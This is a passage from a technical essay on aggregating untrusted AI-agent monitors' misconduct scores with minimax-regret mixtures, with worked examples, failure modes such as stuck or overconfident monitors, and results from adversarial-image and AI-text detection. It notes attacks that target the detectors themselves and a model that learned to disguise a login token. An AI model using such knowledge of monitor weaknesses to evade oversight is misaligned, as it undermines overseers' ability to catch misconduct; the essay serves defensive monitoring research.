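C and D have no weight because a report that protects the developer if A or E is right also protects it if C or D is right. Their zero weights don't mean that they are poor monitors. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2026) gives a general limit on how many members of a class need positive weight. Without past data, this limit equals the number of possible verdicts, so two monitors are always enough for a yes-or-no question.

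### Why channel capacity appears

A communication channel, such as a telephone line, takes an input and returns an output that may be garbled. Mutual information measures how much the output reveals about the input, and it depends on the channel and on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's capacity is the largest mutual information the sender can reach by adjusting those frequencies.

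In the theorem, the input is the choice of monitor and the output is the verdict. If all the monitors give the same score, the verdict gives no information about which monitor produced it, so the capacity is zero. If one monitor gives 0 and another gives 1, the verdict identifies its source, and the capacity is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (one bit). The capacity for A and E is in between, at 0.48 nats (0.69 bits). Under their capacity-achieving weights, E produces 47% of all verdicts, 98% of "misconduct" verdicts and 8% of "innocent" verdicts.

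The same quantity measures regret because a developer who reports the mixture lacks only the knowledge of which monitor is right. The extra loss comes entirely from the part of the outcome that depends on this. When the monitors nearly agree, that part is small, so not knowing adds little loss. Similarly, Jeon and Van Roy prove that, over repeated predictions, an ideal Bayesian learner's total regret equals the total information the data contain about their source.

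The theorem comes from data compression. A good code for a distribution q uses about −log₂ q(x) bits for outcome x, so likely outcomes get short codes. If the true distribution is p_k, the code is longer than necessary by D(p_k||q) bits on average, and engineers call this excess the code's redundancy. Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko each showed in 1979 that the smallest worst-case redundancy equals a channel capacity. Lee Davisson and Alberto Leon-Garcia used this connection in 1980 to find minimax codes, and David Haussler extended the theorem in 1997 to very general classes of distributions, including infinite classes.

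### The least favourable prior

A Bayesian who believed that A was right with probability 0.527 and E with probability 0.473 would also choose the minimax report, 0.436, because it minimises average regret. Statisticians call this prior least favourable because no other prior gives the Bayesian a higher average regret. The developer doesn't have to believe it. Its weights depend only on the scores, so they would be the same even if E had a long record of false alarms.

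A prior can be least favourable for regret without being least favourable for loss. To minimise its worst-case expected log loss, the developer would report 0.50, which has an expected loss of 0.69 whichever monitor is right. The least favourable prior for loss puts a weight of 0.545 on E. The weakness of minimising worst-case loss is again that the developer would report 0.50 whenever some monitors score above 0.50 and others below, regardless of the exact scores. The largest regret of this report is 0.60, compared with 0.48 for the minimax-regret report.

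The link with capacity also depends on using log loss. No and Weissman describe estimating a number between −a and a from one noisy measurement under squared error loss. For a between about 1.05 and 1.67, the capacity-achieving prior puts half its weight on each end of the range, but the least favourable prior for squared error needs at least three points. A developer who cares about something other than log loss, such as the number of missed leaks, can't assume that the capacity-achieving weights are the minimax choice.

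### Computing the weights

For more than a few monitors and outcomes, there is rarely a formula for the weights, but a simple algorithm finds them. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published it independently in 1972 to compute channel capacities. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, give an extended version, which reduces to these steps when one of the monitors is right and there are no past data:

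1. Give every monitor a positive weight, for example an equal one.
2. Compute the mixture and each monitor's regret, D(p_k||q_w).
3. Compare the weighted average of the regrets with the largest regret. Stop if they differ by less than the chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, multiply each monitor's weight by e raised to the power of its regret, rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and return to step 2.

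The stopping test works because the capacity always lies between the average regret and the largest regret. The average regret is I(w) for the current weights, so it cannot exceed the capacity, which is the maximum of I(w) over all weights. The largest regret of any report is at least the minimax value, which equals the capacity. A developer who stops early therefore knows that its report's largest regret exceeds the lowest possible one by at most the gap between the two figures.

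For A and E, the first mixture is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.46. Its regret is 0.521 if A is right and 0.435 if E is right. The algorithm multiplies A's weight by e^0.521, or 1.684, and E's by e^0.435, or 1.546. After rescaling, the weights are 0.521 and 0.479, and the new mixture is 0.441.

| Updates | Weight on A | Mixture | Regret if A is right | Regret if E is right | Capacity lies between |
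|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.5214 | 0.4354 | 0.4784 and 0.5214 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.441 | 0.4885 | 0.4697 | 0.4795 and 0.4885 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.437 | 0.4815 | 0.4774 | 0.4796 and 0.4815 |
| Limit | 0.527 | 0.436 | 0.4796 | 0.4796 | 0.4796 |

Two updates bring the largest regret to within 0.002 of the minimum, but the weight of a monitor that should end up with none can take longer to shrink. If the developer includes C, whose regret at the limit is 0.445, each late update multiplies its weight by only e^(0.445 − 0.480), or about 0.97, so it takes nearly 70 updates to reduce that weight tenfold. Starting a monitor's weight at zero to save time is risky, because the updates multiply the weight and so can never raise it above zero.

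### How much better another rule could do

A rule that guards against the worst case might do badly in ordinary cases. For log loss, there is a limit to how often this can happen. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, restate a short proof of it. Take any mixture q_w and any rival report r. The probabilities in r sum to 1, and one can write that sum as the average of r/q_w over verdicts from the mixture. Since the exponential function is convex, it follows that

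Σ w_k exp[D(p_k||q_w) − D(p_k||r)] ≤ 1.

If the rival lowers the regret by at least g for every monitor in some set, each of them contributes at least w_k e^g to the sum, so their total weight is at most e^(−g). For example, relying on A lowers the regret by 0.48 if A is right. Monitors with at least that reduction can have a total weight of at most e^(−0.48), or 0.62, and A's weight is 0.527.

Neri Merhav and Meir Feder proved a stronger result in 1995 for the capacity-achieving weights. As No and Weissman present it, for any rule and any fraction ε, the regret exceeds (1 − ε) times the capacity for all members of the class except a set with a total weight of at most e^(1 − ε × capacity), with capacity in nats. If the capacity is 100 nats, no rule can keep its regret at least 10% below the capacity on members that make up more than about 0.01% of the class by weight.

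For a panel of monitors, this result is almost useless. The capacity for one yes-or-no verdict is at most 0.69, so the limit on the exceptional set's weight is always above 1 and excludes nothing. Even with a long record of actions, the capacity is at most the logarithm of the number of monitors. To show that no rule halves the regret on more than 1% of the class, a developer would need over 70,000 monitors. The result is more informative about classes with continuous parameters, such as all possible rates of misconduct. "Most" also means most of the capacity-achieving weight, so monitors with no weight, such as C and D, do not count.

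### Prediction from past data

A developer that knows how some earlier actions turned out can do better than a fixed report. Bondaschi and Gastpar's 2025 paper extends the theorem to this case, in which the past outcomes come from the same unknown source as the next one. The minimax regret is then the largest conditional mutual information, meaning the information that the next outcome gives about the source beyond what the past outcomes gave. To reach it, the developer starts from the prior that attains this maximum, updates it on the past outcomes by Bayes' rule, and reports the mixture under the updated weights. Bondaschi and Gastpar's 2026 paper shows that the equal-regret condition still holds, with regret averaged over the past outcomes as well.

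Suppose the developer knows the truth about one earlier action that A also scored at 0.02 and E at 0.90. Suppose also that the same monitor is right about both actions. The best prior weight on E rises from 0.47 to about 0.63. The developer reports 0.89 for the new action if the earlier one was misconduct and 0.15 if it was innocent. The largest regret falls from 0.48 to 0.14. The prior changes because the developer now wants the new outcome to be informative given the earlier one, which already provides most of the information about which monitor is right. A developer who computed the weights without data and then updated them on the earlier outcome would not get the minimax report.

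The two papers also consider an event whose rate is constant but unknown, such as misconduct by one agent at one kind of task. If the developer has n past sequences and must predict another of the same length, the smallest worst-case regret for the whole sequence is roughly ½ ln(1 + 1/n). That is 0.35 for one past sequence, 0.05 for ten and 0.005 for a hundred. The developer can come close to it by adding about one half to both the count of misconduct and the count of innocent actions before computing the rate. Rates near zero, where most misconduct rates presumably lie, are slightly harder. With many past sequences, the best amount to add is about 0.509, which also replaces the ½ in the formula.

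All this assumes that past and future outcomes come from the same source. That assumption would have been false, for example, for the OpenAI model that learned to disguise a login token.

### When no monitor is right

The true probability may match none of the scores. Regret then compares the developer with the best monitor, whose own score is also wrong. If the true probability is s, the regret of reporting q is

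D(s||q) − min over k of D(s||p_k).

For A and E, the guarantee of 0.48 holds when s is between 0.02 and 0.90. The regret against each monitor is linear in s, so the regret against the better one is the larger of two linear functions. It equals 0.48 at both scores and cannot be higher between them. The guarantee fails outside that range. If the action is certainly misconduct, E's log loss is 0.11 and the log loss of the developer's report of 0.436 is 0.83, so the regret is about 0.73.

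A developer who wants to allow for every possible truth should take the highest probability that any monitor gives to each outcome and rescale these to sum to 1. Information theorists call this rule normalised maximum likelihood, and it goes back to Yuri Shtarkov. The highest probabilities are 0.90 for misconduct and 0.98 for innocence, so the reported probability of misconduct is 0.90/1.88, or 0.479. The regret is at most ln 1.88, or 0.63, whether or not the action is misconduct. This wider guarantee adds about a third to the worst-case regret.

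Vituri and Feder place both rules in one framework. They assume the truth belongs to a larger class than the one the developer competes with, and they show that the minimax regret is the largest value of the mutual information minus a penalty. The penalty is the average divergence from each possible truth to its nearest member of the smaller class. The result reduces to the original theorem when the two classes are the same, because the penalty is then zero, and to Shtarkov's rule when the larger class contains every distribution. The only change to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is to subtract each truth's penalty from its divergence before updating the weights.

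With plenty of data, truths outside the smaller class add little to the regret. In one of Vituri and Feder's calculations, the developer competes with the best rate between 25% and 75%, but the true rate can be anything. After either 100 or 1,000 observations, the regret on the next outcome is about 0.2% higher than if the true rate were sure to be in that range. The best prior puts little weight on distant truths, because the penalty there is large. But this result is for long runs of independent observations, and a developer with five scores for one action has no such data. Vituri and Feder also cite an infinite-dimensional example in which even a slight enlargement of the class makes its capacity grow much faster as data accumulate.

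They also consider a developer who may mix only members of the smaller class. In the same example, this restriction adds about 0.3 bits in total to the regret over a sequence, regardless of its length. For A and E it adds nothing, because 0.479 is already a mixture of their scores.

### Large classes

Adding monitors can raise the capacity but never lower it, because the opponent can always give the new ones no weight. For a single yes-or-no verdict, the capacity cannot exceed 0.69. Over a record of many actions, it can keep growing, up to the logarithm of the number of monitors. For example, 1,024 monitors could each be certain of a different pattern of misconduct across ten actions, covering every possible pattern. The capacity would then be ln 1,024, or 6.93, and the minimax mixture would give each action a 0.50 probability of misconduct, regardless of earlier actions. The guarantee would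 still hold, but a developer could get the same one without any monitors by always reporting 0.50.

For classes with continuous parameters, Vituri and Feder give a formula in which capacity grows by roughly ½ ln n per parameter over n observations. With 1,000 actions that is about 3.5 per parameter, so one unknown rate adds only about 0.0035 to the loss per action. By the same estimate, 200 parameters would add 0.69 per action, which equals the loss from always reporting 0.50. Feder and colleagues point out that modern neural networks have far more parameters than this, so a bound based on the capacity of the whole class gives no useful guarantee.

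Minimax regret depends on how many clearly different members a class has. Jeon and Van Roy present a bound due to Yang and Barron. If every member is within a divergence of ε per action from one of N representatives, the minimax regret per action over T actions is at most (ln N)/T + ε. Suppose 1,000 monitors fall into five groups of near-copies, each within 0.002 of its representative. Over 100 actions the bound is about 0.018, compared with 0.069 from counting all 1,000 separately.

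Feder and colleagues go further and argue that a learner should put nearly equal weights on all members of a large class instead of trying to equalise regrets. The regret is then small if the true member has many close neighbours and large if it has few. For any group around the true member, the regret is at most −ln of the group's total weight, plus the largest divergence within the group.

With equal weights on the five monitors, the developer reports their mean, 0.204. The four monitors with low scores have a combined weight of 0.8, so if A is right, the bound on regret is 0.24, and the actual regret is 0.16. If E is right, the bound is ln 5, or 1.61, and the actual regret is 1.13. The minimax report has a regret of 0.48 in both cases. Equal weights therefore favour whatever most of the monitors report, even if those monitors are copies of one model.

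## Combining yes-or-no verdicts on one action

*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) uses the capacity-achieving prior to combine detectors that nobody can test. In the paper, an attacker uses one of several known methods to alter a picture slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. The defender has several detectors, each of which estimates the probability that someone has tampered with the picture, but no pictures for testing or retraining them. A developer with five monitors and no validation set is in a similar position, with actions in place of pictures and misconduct in place of tampering.

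### The construction and its assumptions

For each item, the defender collects the detectors' scores, computes the capacity-achieving weights and reports the mixture. If the mixture exceeds a chosen threshold, the defender flags the item. The method needs no past data, but it also doesn't use earlier items to improve later verdicts.

Granese and colleagues assume that, for each method of attack, at least one detector accurately distinguishes clean pictures from those altered by that method. The defender does not know which method the attacker will use, and so does not know which detector to believe. For a panel of monitors, the equivalent assumption is that, for each kind of misconduct the agent might commit, at least one monitor recognises it, which excludes agents that no monitor catches.

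In their model, the attacker also has a fixed probability of tampering with each picture, but this probability does not appear in the solution. The combined score therefore reflects how rare misconduct is only if the monitors' own scores do.

The paper also bounds the error rate on a new attack that no detector was trained to recognise. The bound is the sum of the error rate on known attacks, a distance between the new altered pictures and the old ones, and a term for any change in which pictures count as altered. The distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of pictures under the two kinds of attack. If half of an agent's misconduct is of a sort that never occurred before, the distance is at least 1, so the bound does not rule out an error rate of 100%. The bound also holds for any detector, so it is no reason to prefer this one. A developer cannot calculate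 it without examples of the new misconduct.

### From worst-case loss to worst-case regret

Granese and colleagues first try to minimize worst-case loss. They compute the expected log loss of a report q, treating each detector's score in turn as the true probability, and look for the q whose largest loss is smallest. They write that this problem "is not tractable computationally" and switch to regret. But for a yes-or-no verdict, the problem is easy to solve by hand, and the solution is a better reason to switch.

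Let θ be the log-odds of the report, θ = ln(q/(1 − q)), also written logit(q). It is zero when q is 0.50, positive above that and negative below. If a monitor with score p is right, the expected log loss of reporting q is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = ln(1 + e^θ) − θp.

At q = 0.50 this equals ln 2, or 0.69, whatever p is. Now suppose that the lowest score is below one half and the highest is above it. If the developer reports more than 0.50, θ is positive, and the loss if the lowest score is right is more than

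ln(1 + e^θ) − θ/2 = ln(e^(θ/2) + e^(−θ/2)).

The sum in brackets is a positive number plus its reciprocal, which exceeds 2 unless both are 1, so the loss exceeds ln 2. If the developer reports less than 0.50, the same argument applies to the highest score. The best report is therefore exactly 0.50, whether the scores are 0.49 and 0.51 or 0.001 and 0.999.

When all the scores are on the same side of one half, the best report is the score nearest one half. Without E, for example, the developer would report D's 0.05. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* sets out the general fact behind both results, which is that minimising worst-case log loss leads to the distribution with the highest entropy among those considered possible. The developer therefore reports the most uncertain probability that the monitors' scores allow.

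Granese and colleagues reach regret through an upper bound. Expected log loss is the sum of entropy and regret, so the largest loss cannot exceed the largest entropy plus the largest regret. The developer's report does not affect the entropies, so they minimise the largest regret. For the five monitors, the bound at the minimax-regret report of 0.436 is 0.33 + 0.48, or about 0.80 before rounding, and the worst-case loss of that report is also 0.80. Reporting 0.50 would have a worst-case loss of only 0.69. Minimising the bound does not minimise the original quantity, so the case for regret has to rest on the merits of regret itself. (The 2024 paper uses the phrase "average worst-case regret" for both objectives. An earlier version, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, calls the first one a "minimax cross-entropy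 risk", which is clearer.)

### A formula for two outcomes

The regret of reporting q is the same expression as the loss, less the entropy of the score:

D(p||q) = ln(1 + e^θ) − θp − H(p).

The first two terms are linear in p, and entropy is concave, so subtracting it makes the regret convex in p. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the endpoints, so between the lowest score, p_min, and the highest, p_max, the regret never exceeds the larger of the regrets at those two scores. The developer can therefore ignore every other monitor. *Intrinsic Capacity* (2017) proves more generally that a monitor needs no weight if some mixture of the others would give the same distribution.

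At the minimax report, the regrets for the two extreme scores are equal. Setting them equal cancels the term ln(1 + e^θ) and gives

logit(q) = (H(p_min) − H(p_max))/(p_max − p_min),

with entropy in nats. For the posted script, the entropies are 0.098 for the score of 0.02 and 0.325 for the score of 0.90. Their difference is −0.227, and dividing it by 0.88 gives log-odds of −0.258. The report is 1/(1 + e^0.258), or 0.436.

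Engineers have long known this solution, because two monitors with two possible verdicts form the simplest kind of communication channel. *No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e* (Kumar and Manolakos, 2012) credits the formulas to a 1955 paper by R. Silverman. *Sequential Transmission Over Binary Asymmetric Channels With Feedback* (2021) derives them instead by finding the weights that maximize mutual information. Granese and colleagues compute their weights with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starting from equal weights on four detectors, but for yes-or-no verdicts the formula gives the same report in one step.

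On a graph of entropy against probability, the formula makes the log-odds of the report equal to minus the slope of the straight line between the points for the lowest and highest scores. Because the entropy curve is concave, this slope falls when either point moves to the right, so raising the lowest or the highest score always raises the report.

Kumar and Manolakos prove that each of the two extreme scores gets a weight between 1/e and 1 − 1/e, or about 37% and 63%, so the report is always near the middle of the gap between them. For scores of 0.02 and 0.90, it had to be between 0.34 and 0.58. A developer who wants a rough answer can use the midpoint, here 0.46, which is never off by more than about 13% of the gap. The score closer to 0 or 1 gets slightly more weight, so the report in this example is below the midpoint.

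### What the other monitors contribute

The table compares the minimax-regret report with other ways to combine the scores for the posted script and shows how each result changes with the panel.

| Panel | Highest score | Mean | Median | Minimax-loss report | Minimax-regret report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five monitors | 0.90 | 0.204 | 0.030 | 0.50 | 0.436 |
| The five, plus 100 monitors at 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.436 |
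| E scores 0.99 instead of 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.222 | 0.030 | 0.50 | 0.511 |
| E scores 0.30 instead of 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.030 | 0.30 | 0.138 |
| Without E | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.034 |

Adding a hundred monitors that score the script at 0.05 reduces the mean from 0.204 to 0.057 but leaves the minimax-regret report at 0.436. The report would also be 0.436 if 104 monitors scored the script at 0.90 and one scored it at 0.02. As with Savage's committee, the number of members who hold an opinion makes no difference, so nobody can outvote E by adding copies of A.

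The report depends heavily on E, falling from 0.436 to 0.034 if E is missing. A monitor can therefore raise the alarm even when it is the only one that detects some kind of misconduct, which suits the assumption that one monitor is effective for each kind. But a single monitor prone to false alarms can also raise the report on any number of innocent actions.

However, one monitor's high score can raise the combined score only so far. With the lowest score at 0.02, even a score of 1 from E would raise the combined score to only 0.525. A developer who flags actions at 0.50 would let the posted script through, so the developer has to choose a threshold that suits the combined scores rather than reuse one from a single monitor.

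### Broken monitors

The formula depends only on the lowest and highest scores, so a monitor that always gives the same extreme score can determine one of the two. An ordinary software fault could cause this, for example if a program returns 0 whenever it fails to read the monitor's answer. The formula still works at 0 and 1, where the entropy is zero.

With one monitor stuck at 0, the report becomes

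logit(q) = −H(p_max)/p_max.

It depends only on the highest of the remaining scores and rises with it, so the developer is in effect ranking actions by their highest score. With one monitor stuck at 1, it becomes

logit(q) = H(p_min)/(1 − p_min),

which ranks actions by their lowest score. If one monitor is stuck at each end, both entropies are zero and the report is 0.50 for every action. Here are the results for three actions: a routine one that all five working monitors score at 0.02, the posted script, and a blatant leak that all five score at 0.90.

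| Action | Five working monitors | Plus one stuck at 0 | Plus one stuck at 1 | Plus one stuck at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine action | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| Posted script | 0.436 | 0.411 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| Blatant leak | 0.900 | 0.411 | 0.963 | 0.500 |

A monitor stuck at 0 does limited harm. The script and the leak now have the same score, but both still score far above the routine action, and the developer can compensate by lowering the threshold. Small scores shrink by a factor of about e, and no score can exceed 0.50. Information theorists call the corresponding channel a Z-channel. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023) gives its capacity, which in this setting is ln(1 + e^(−H(p_max)/p_max)). For the posted script this is 0.53, so the stuck monitor raises the guaranteed limit on regret from 0.48 to 0.53.

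A monitor stuck at 1 is much worse for a panel of specialists. It raises the routine action's score from 0.02 to 0.525 and gives the posted script the same score. At a threshold of 0.50, the developer would flag everything. Raising the threshold would not help, because an action now scores well above the rest only if every working monitor gives it a high score. If each kind of misconduct has one monitor that detects it and several that do not, the lowest score is low whether or not the action is misconduct. The blatant leak still scores well above the rest, but the developer needed a panel least for that case.

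Without any labels, a developer can find a monitor that is always stuck by looking for a constant score in the traffic log. A monitor that sticks only on certain actions is harder to notice. Discarding the most extreme scores before combining them would remove a stuck monitor's score, but for the posted script it would also remove E's.

### Overconfident monitors

In the formula, "the regret if monitor E is right" means the regret if the probability of misconduct is exactly 0.90, as E reported. It does not mean that E has correctly recognised misconduct. The formula treats each monitor's report in turn as the true probability, so an overconfident monitor counts as much as a calibrated one.

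The difference can be large. In the invented record from earlier, only 15% of the actions that E scored at 0.90 were misconduct. If the developer knew this and replaced E's score with 0.15, the minimax report for the posted script would fall from 0.436 to 0.076. If the true probability is 0.15 but the developer doesn't know it, reporting 0.436 has an expected log loss of 0.61, compared with 0.49 for relying on D, the best of the five monitors here. The guarantee still holds, because the gap is much smaller than the guaranteed maximum of 0.48, but reporting the plain mean would have reduced the expected loss to 0.43.

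Monitor A ranked every action on its invented record correctly, so it would count as effective in the sense that Granese and colleagues use. Yet the formula treats its score of 0.02 as a 98% chance that the script is harmless. For the method to work well, a monitor therefore needs to be effective and also give scores that are roughly accurate as probabilities.

Overconfidence tends to increase a monitor's weight. If two monitors have the same evidence but one exaggerates, its score is more extreme and so more likely to be the lowest or highest on the panel, in which case the more cautious monitor has no weight.

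Exaggerated scores are common when developers take them from a language model's internal probabilities for the words "yes" and "no". In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had AI judges check factual claims against documents and answer in a fixed format. GPT-4.1-mini gave its chosen answer a probability above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases on three public test sets. Three Qwen3.5 models tended to give higher probabilities when their answers were wrong. Qi and colleagues get better confidence estimates from the judge's written reasoning, for example by checking whether its steps agree with its verdict, but they need labelled examples to fit the formula that combines such checks.

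Suppose five monitors have scores like these, with each "yes" above 0.999 and each "no" below 0.001. If they all agree, the combined report is close to 0 or 1. If they disagree in any way, it is between 0.498 and 0.502. The developer can therefore tell whether the monitors were unanimous, but little else. One dissenter in a hundred monitors has almost the same effect as fifty, and the ranking among disputed actions depends on differences in the third decimal place.

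Asking the model to state a probability can help. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares stated probabilities with internal ones on 490 pairs of answers, where a judge estimated the chance that the first answer was better. Most internal probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. Those below 0.2 averaged 0.03, but the first answer was better in 31% of those cases. Stated probabilities below 0.2 averaged 0.17, and the first answer was better in 12% of those cases. Across the whole range, the average gap between probability and frequency was 0.27 for internal probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. These results don't come from monitoring agents, but the same error would matter there. If a monitor's 0.03 really meant 0.31 and a second monitor correctly reported 0.90, the minimax report should be 0.62, but the uncorrected scores give 0.45.

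*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) defines worst-case regret differently, using the meaning of the forecasts. Two experts each see a private signal and honestly report the probability it implies. The worst case is taken over the experts' shared prior and the quality of their signals, instead of over which expert is right. Under those assumptions, agreement between the experts is itself evidence. If one action in ten is misconduct and two monitors with independent signals each report 0.02, the combined probability is about 0.004, because each report is separate evidence that the action is innocent. The minimax mixture would still be 0.02, because it can't fall outside the range of the scores. But the lower figure requires honest, calibrated monitors with independent errors, and a developer with untrusted monitors has no grounds to assume any of these.

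### More than two outcomes

The middle monitors lose all their weight because a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers. Each report is therefore a point on a line, and any point between the two ends is a mixture of them. With three outcomes, the reports are points in a triangle, and a third monitor's report may lie off the line between the other two. This is why the number of monitors that need weight never exceeds the number of distinct outcomes.

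The same monitor scores can lead to different probabilities of misconduct depending on how finely the developer divides the outcomes, so the developer should settle the categories before seeing any scores. Suppose three monitors assess whether an action is innocent, a minor violation or a serious one. Each monitor assigns a probability of 0.90 to a different answer and 0.05 to each of the others. By symmetry, each monitor has a weight of one third, and the mixture gives each answer a probability of one third. The total probability of misconduct, minor or serious, is then 0.67. If the developer instead adds up each monitor's two misconduct probabilities first, the scores are 0.10, 0.95 and 0.95, and the minimax report is 0.54.

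If each monitor grades severity from 1 to 10 and the developer converts that grade into a single probability of misconduct, there are still only two outcomes, misconduct or no misconduct. The developer can use the extra detail only if each monitor gives a probability for every grade.

Judging several actions together also adds possible outcomes. Suppose one monitor gives every action a 0 probability of misconduct, a second gives every action 1, and a third gives every action 0.50 and treats the actions as independent. For a single action, the best weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. For two actions, only the third monitor gives any probability to one being misconduct and the other innocent. A mixture without it would have infinite log loss if that happened. The best weights are now 15/34, 15/34 and 4/34 (about 12% for the third monitor).

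*Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) considers a coin whose bias could be anything. For one toss, the capacity-achieving prior puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that never does. With more tosses, weight spreads to more of the biases in between. After n tosses there are n + 1 possible counts of heads, so at most n + 1 biases need any weight. Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues (2026) reduce this limit to roughly n/2 in *The Binomial Channel* and prove that the best weights are unique. A hundred actions by one agent are like a hundred tosses only if its rate of misconduct stays constant. In that case, around fifty claims about that rate could have weight at the same time.

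*MOSAIC* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2024) uses the same minimax mixture to detect text written by AI. At each position in a text, four language models give probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one), and the method recomputes their weights. There are about 32,000 possible tokens for one family of models and 65,000 for another, far more outcomes than in the earlier examples, so the number of outcomes no longer prevents all four models from having weight.

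## Tests of the minimax mixture in other detection tasks

Researchers have tested the minimax mixture on detecting altered pictures and AI-written text. In both tasks, as in agent monitoring, the defender has no labelled examples for choosing between detectors.

### Altered pictures

In 2024, Granese and colleagues published experiments on two standard collections of small pictures, CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers), using an image classifier for each. They trained four small detectors to recognise altered pictures from the classifier's raw output scores. One algorithm made all the training alterations, but with a different objective for each detector. The detectors were weak on their own, and one of them detected none of the altered pictures in one test.

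The baseline was NSS, a detector that looks for disturbances in the statistical patterns of natural scenes. It had done best in earlier work on attackers who use several methods at once. In the main experiments, the attacker altered each picture in up to 13 ways, and the defender got credit only if it caught every version. This rule is strict, since a detector that catches each version 95% of the time, independently, would catch all 13 only about half the time. It is appropriate when the attacker can find out which version gets through.

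The table gives some of the CIFAR10 results. The last two columns show the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of altered pictures.

| Limit on the alteration | Versions of each picture | AUROC, mixture | AUROC, NSS | False alarms, mixture | False alarms, NSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change of 40 across all pixel values | 4 | 0.921 | 0.761 | 26% | 67% |
| 1/32 of the range per pixel value | 12 | 0.823 | 0.830 | 60% | 55% |
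| 1/16 of the range per pixel value | 12 | 0.920 | 0.960 | 30% | 17% |
| 1/8 of the range, plus Square Attack | 13 | 0.889 | 0.094 | 41% | 100% |
| 1/2 of the range per pixel value | 12 | 0.946 | 0.825 | 10% | 100% |

The mixture had the higher AUROC in 19 of the 24 CIFAR10 settings. It did slightly worse when the attacker could change each pixel value only a little, and Granese and colleagues suggest that NSS had an advantage there because it was trained on very similar alterations. Most of the false-alarm rates would be far too high for a monitor that checks thousands of ordinary actions a day.

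The largest gain, 0.795, comes almost entirely from Square Attack, which alters a picture by trial and error, without access to the classifier's internals. Against that attack alone, the mixture had an AUROC of 0.912, while NSS again had 0.094, meaning that it usually scored altered pictures as less suspicious than clean ones. Against each of the other 12 alterations, NSS was slightly better than the mixture, by 0.023 at most. A defender who chose the mixture would give up very little in those 12 cases and avoid NSS's failure against Square Attack, which is what minimax regret is supposed to achieve. But if Square Attack had not been on the list, NSS would have looked like the better choice. The mixture's success was also partly luck, because none of its four small detectors had trained on Square Attack.

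On SVHN the mixture had the higher AUROC in 22 of 24 settings, but some of the published figures for NSS cannot be right. In one setting, NSS is reported to catch 95% of altered pictures with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.94, but the reported AUROC is 0.889. The CIFAR10 results are safer evidence because of these errors.

In a separate set of experiments, the attacker used only the four objectives that the detectors had trained on, which met the method's main assumption that at least one detector recognises each attack. With changes of up to 1/32 of the range, the mixture's AUROC was 0.956 and NSS's was 0.873. With changes of up to 1/8, as in the detectors' training, the mixture's was 0.968 and NSS's was 0.996. Adding NSS to the panel there raised the mixture's AUROC only to 0.971, so a defender who knew that NSS was the best detector would have done better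 to use it alone.

The method needs no labels to set its weights, but someone has to build the detectors it combines. Granese and colleagues report results for six versions of the panel, which differ in how strongly the training images were altered. In the table's first setting, the mixture's AUROC ranged from 0.789 to 0.930 across the six. All six beat every version of NSS the researchers trained, but choosing the best of the six requires labelled examples.

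In all these tests, the attacker targeted only the classifier. When the attacker also targeted all four detectors, with changes of up to 1/4 of the range, the mixture's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.365 in the worst case, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. After the researchers retrained the detectors on attacks of this kind, the best single detector reached 0.362 and the mixture reached 0.546, so mixing helped, but the result was barely better than guessing.

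Granese and colleagues did not compare the capacity-achieving weights with equal weights. The comparison would hardly matter for two detectors, because their capacity-achieving weights are always fairly close to equal, but it could matter for four. If three detectors score a picture at 0.02 and the fourth scores it at 0.90, the mean is 0.24 and the minimax report is 0.436. The experiments are evidence that combining weak detectors can beat a stronger one, but they don't show that the weights were responsible, since a plain mean or the highest of the four scores might have done as well.

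### Text written by AI

MOSAIC, from Dubois and colleagues, measures how surprising a text is to the minimax mixture of several language models' next-token predictions. Human writers tend to choose more surprising words than language models do.

At each token, MOSAIC takes the mixture's log loss on the token that actually appears and subtracts the log loss the mixture would have on average if a single reference model had written the token. The subtraction adjusts for positions that are hard for anyone to predict. The score is the average of these differences, and a high score suggests a human author. Suppose the expected loss at some position is 1.20. A word to which the mixture gave a probability of 0.05 has a log loss of 3.00 and contributes 1.80, which suggests a human. A word with a probability of 0.60 has a log loss of 0.51 and contributes −0.69, which suggests a machine.

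When models predict the next word from a whole vocabulary, more than two of them can get weight. Suppose one model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.90, a second gives "cold" 0.90, and both spread the remaining 0.10 over the same other words. A third model that gives 0.45 to each of the two words gets no weight, because it equals the average of the first two. If the third model gives 0.90 to "windy" instead, all three get a weight of one third. The guaranteed limit on regret then rises from 0.62 to 0.99, which is higher than it can be for a yes-or-no question.

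The weights also adapt to the text without labels. On Bulgarian text, the mixture gave more weight to the panel's two models with more multilingual training.

### How well MOSAIC detects AI text

The main test used RAID, a collection of human texts and imitations of them by 11 AI generators. Binoculars, an earlier detector, compares two language models, and its results depend heavily on which two. Dubois and colleagues tried every pair of the four Falcon models. On text from GPT-4, the AUROC ranged from 0.293 for the worst pair to 0.969 for the best. MOSAIC used all four models and reached 0.955 without anyone having to choose a pair.

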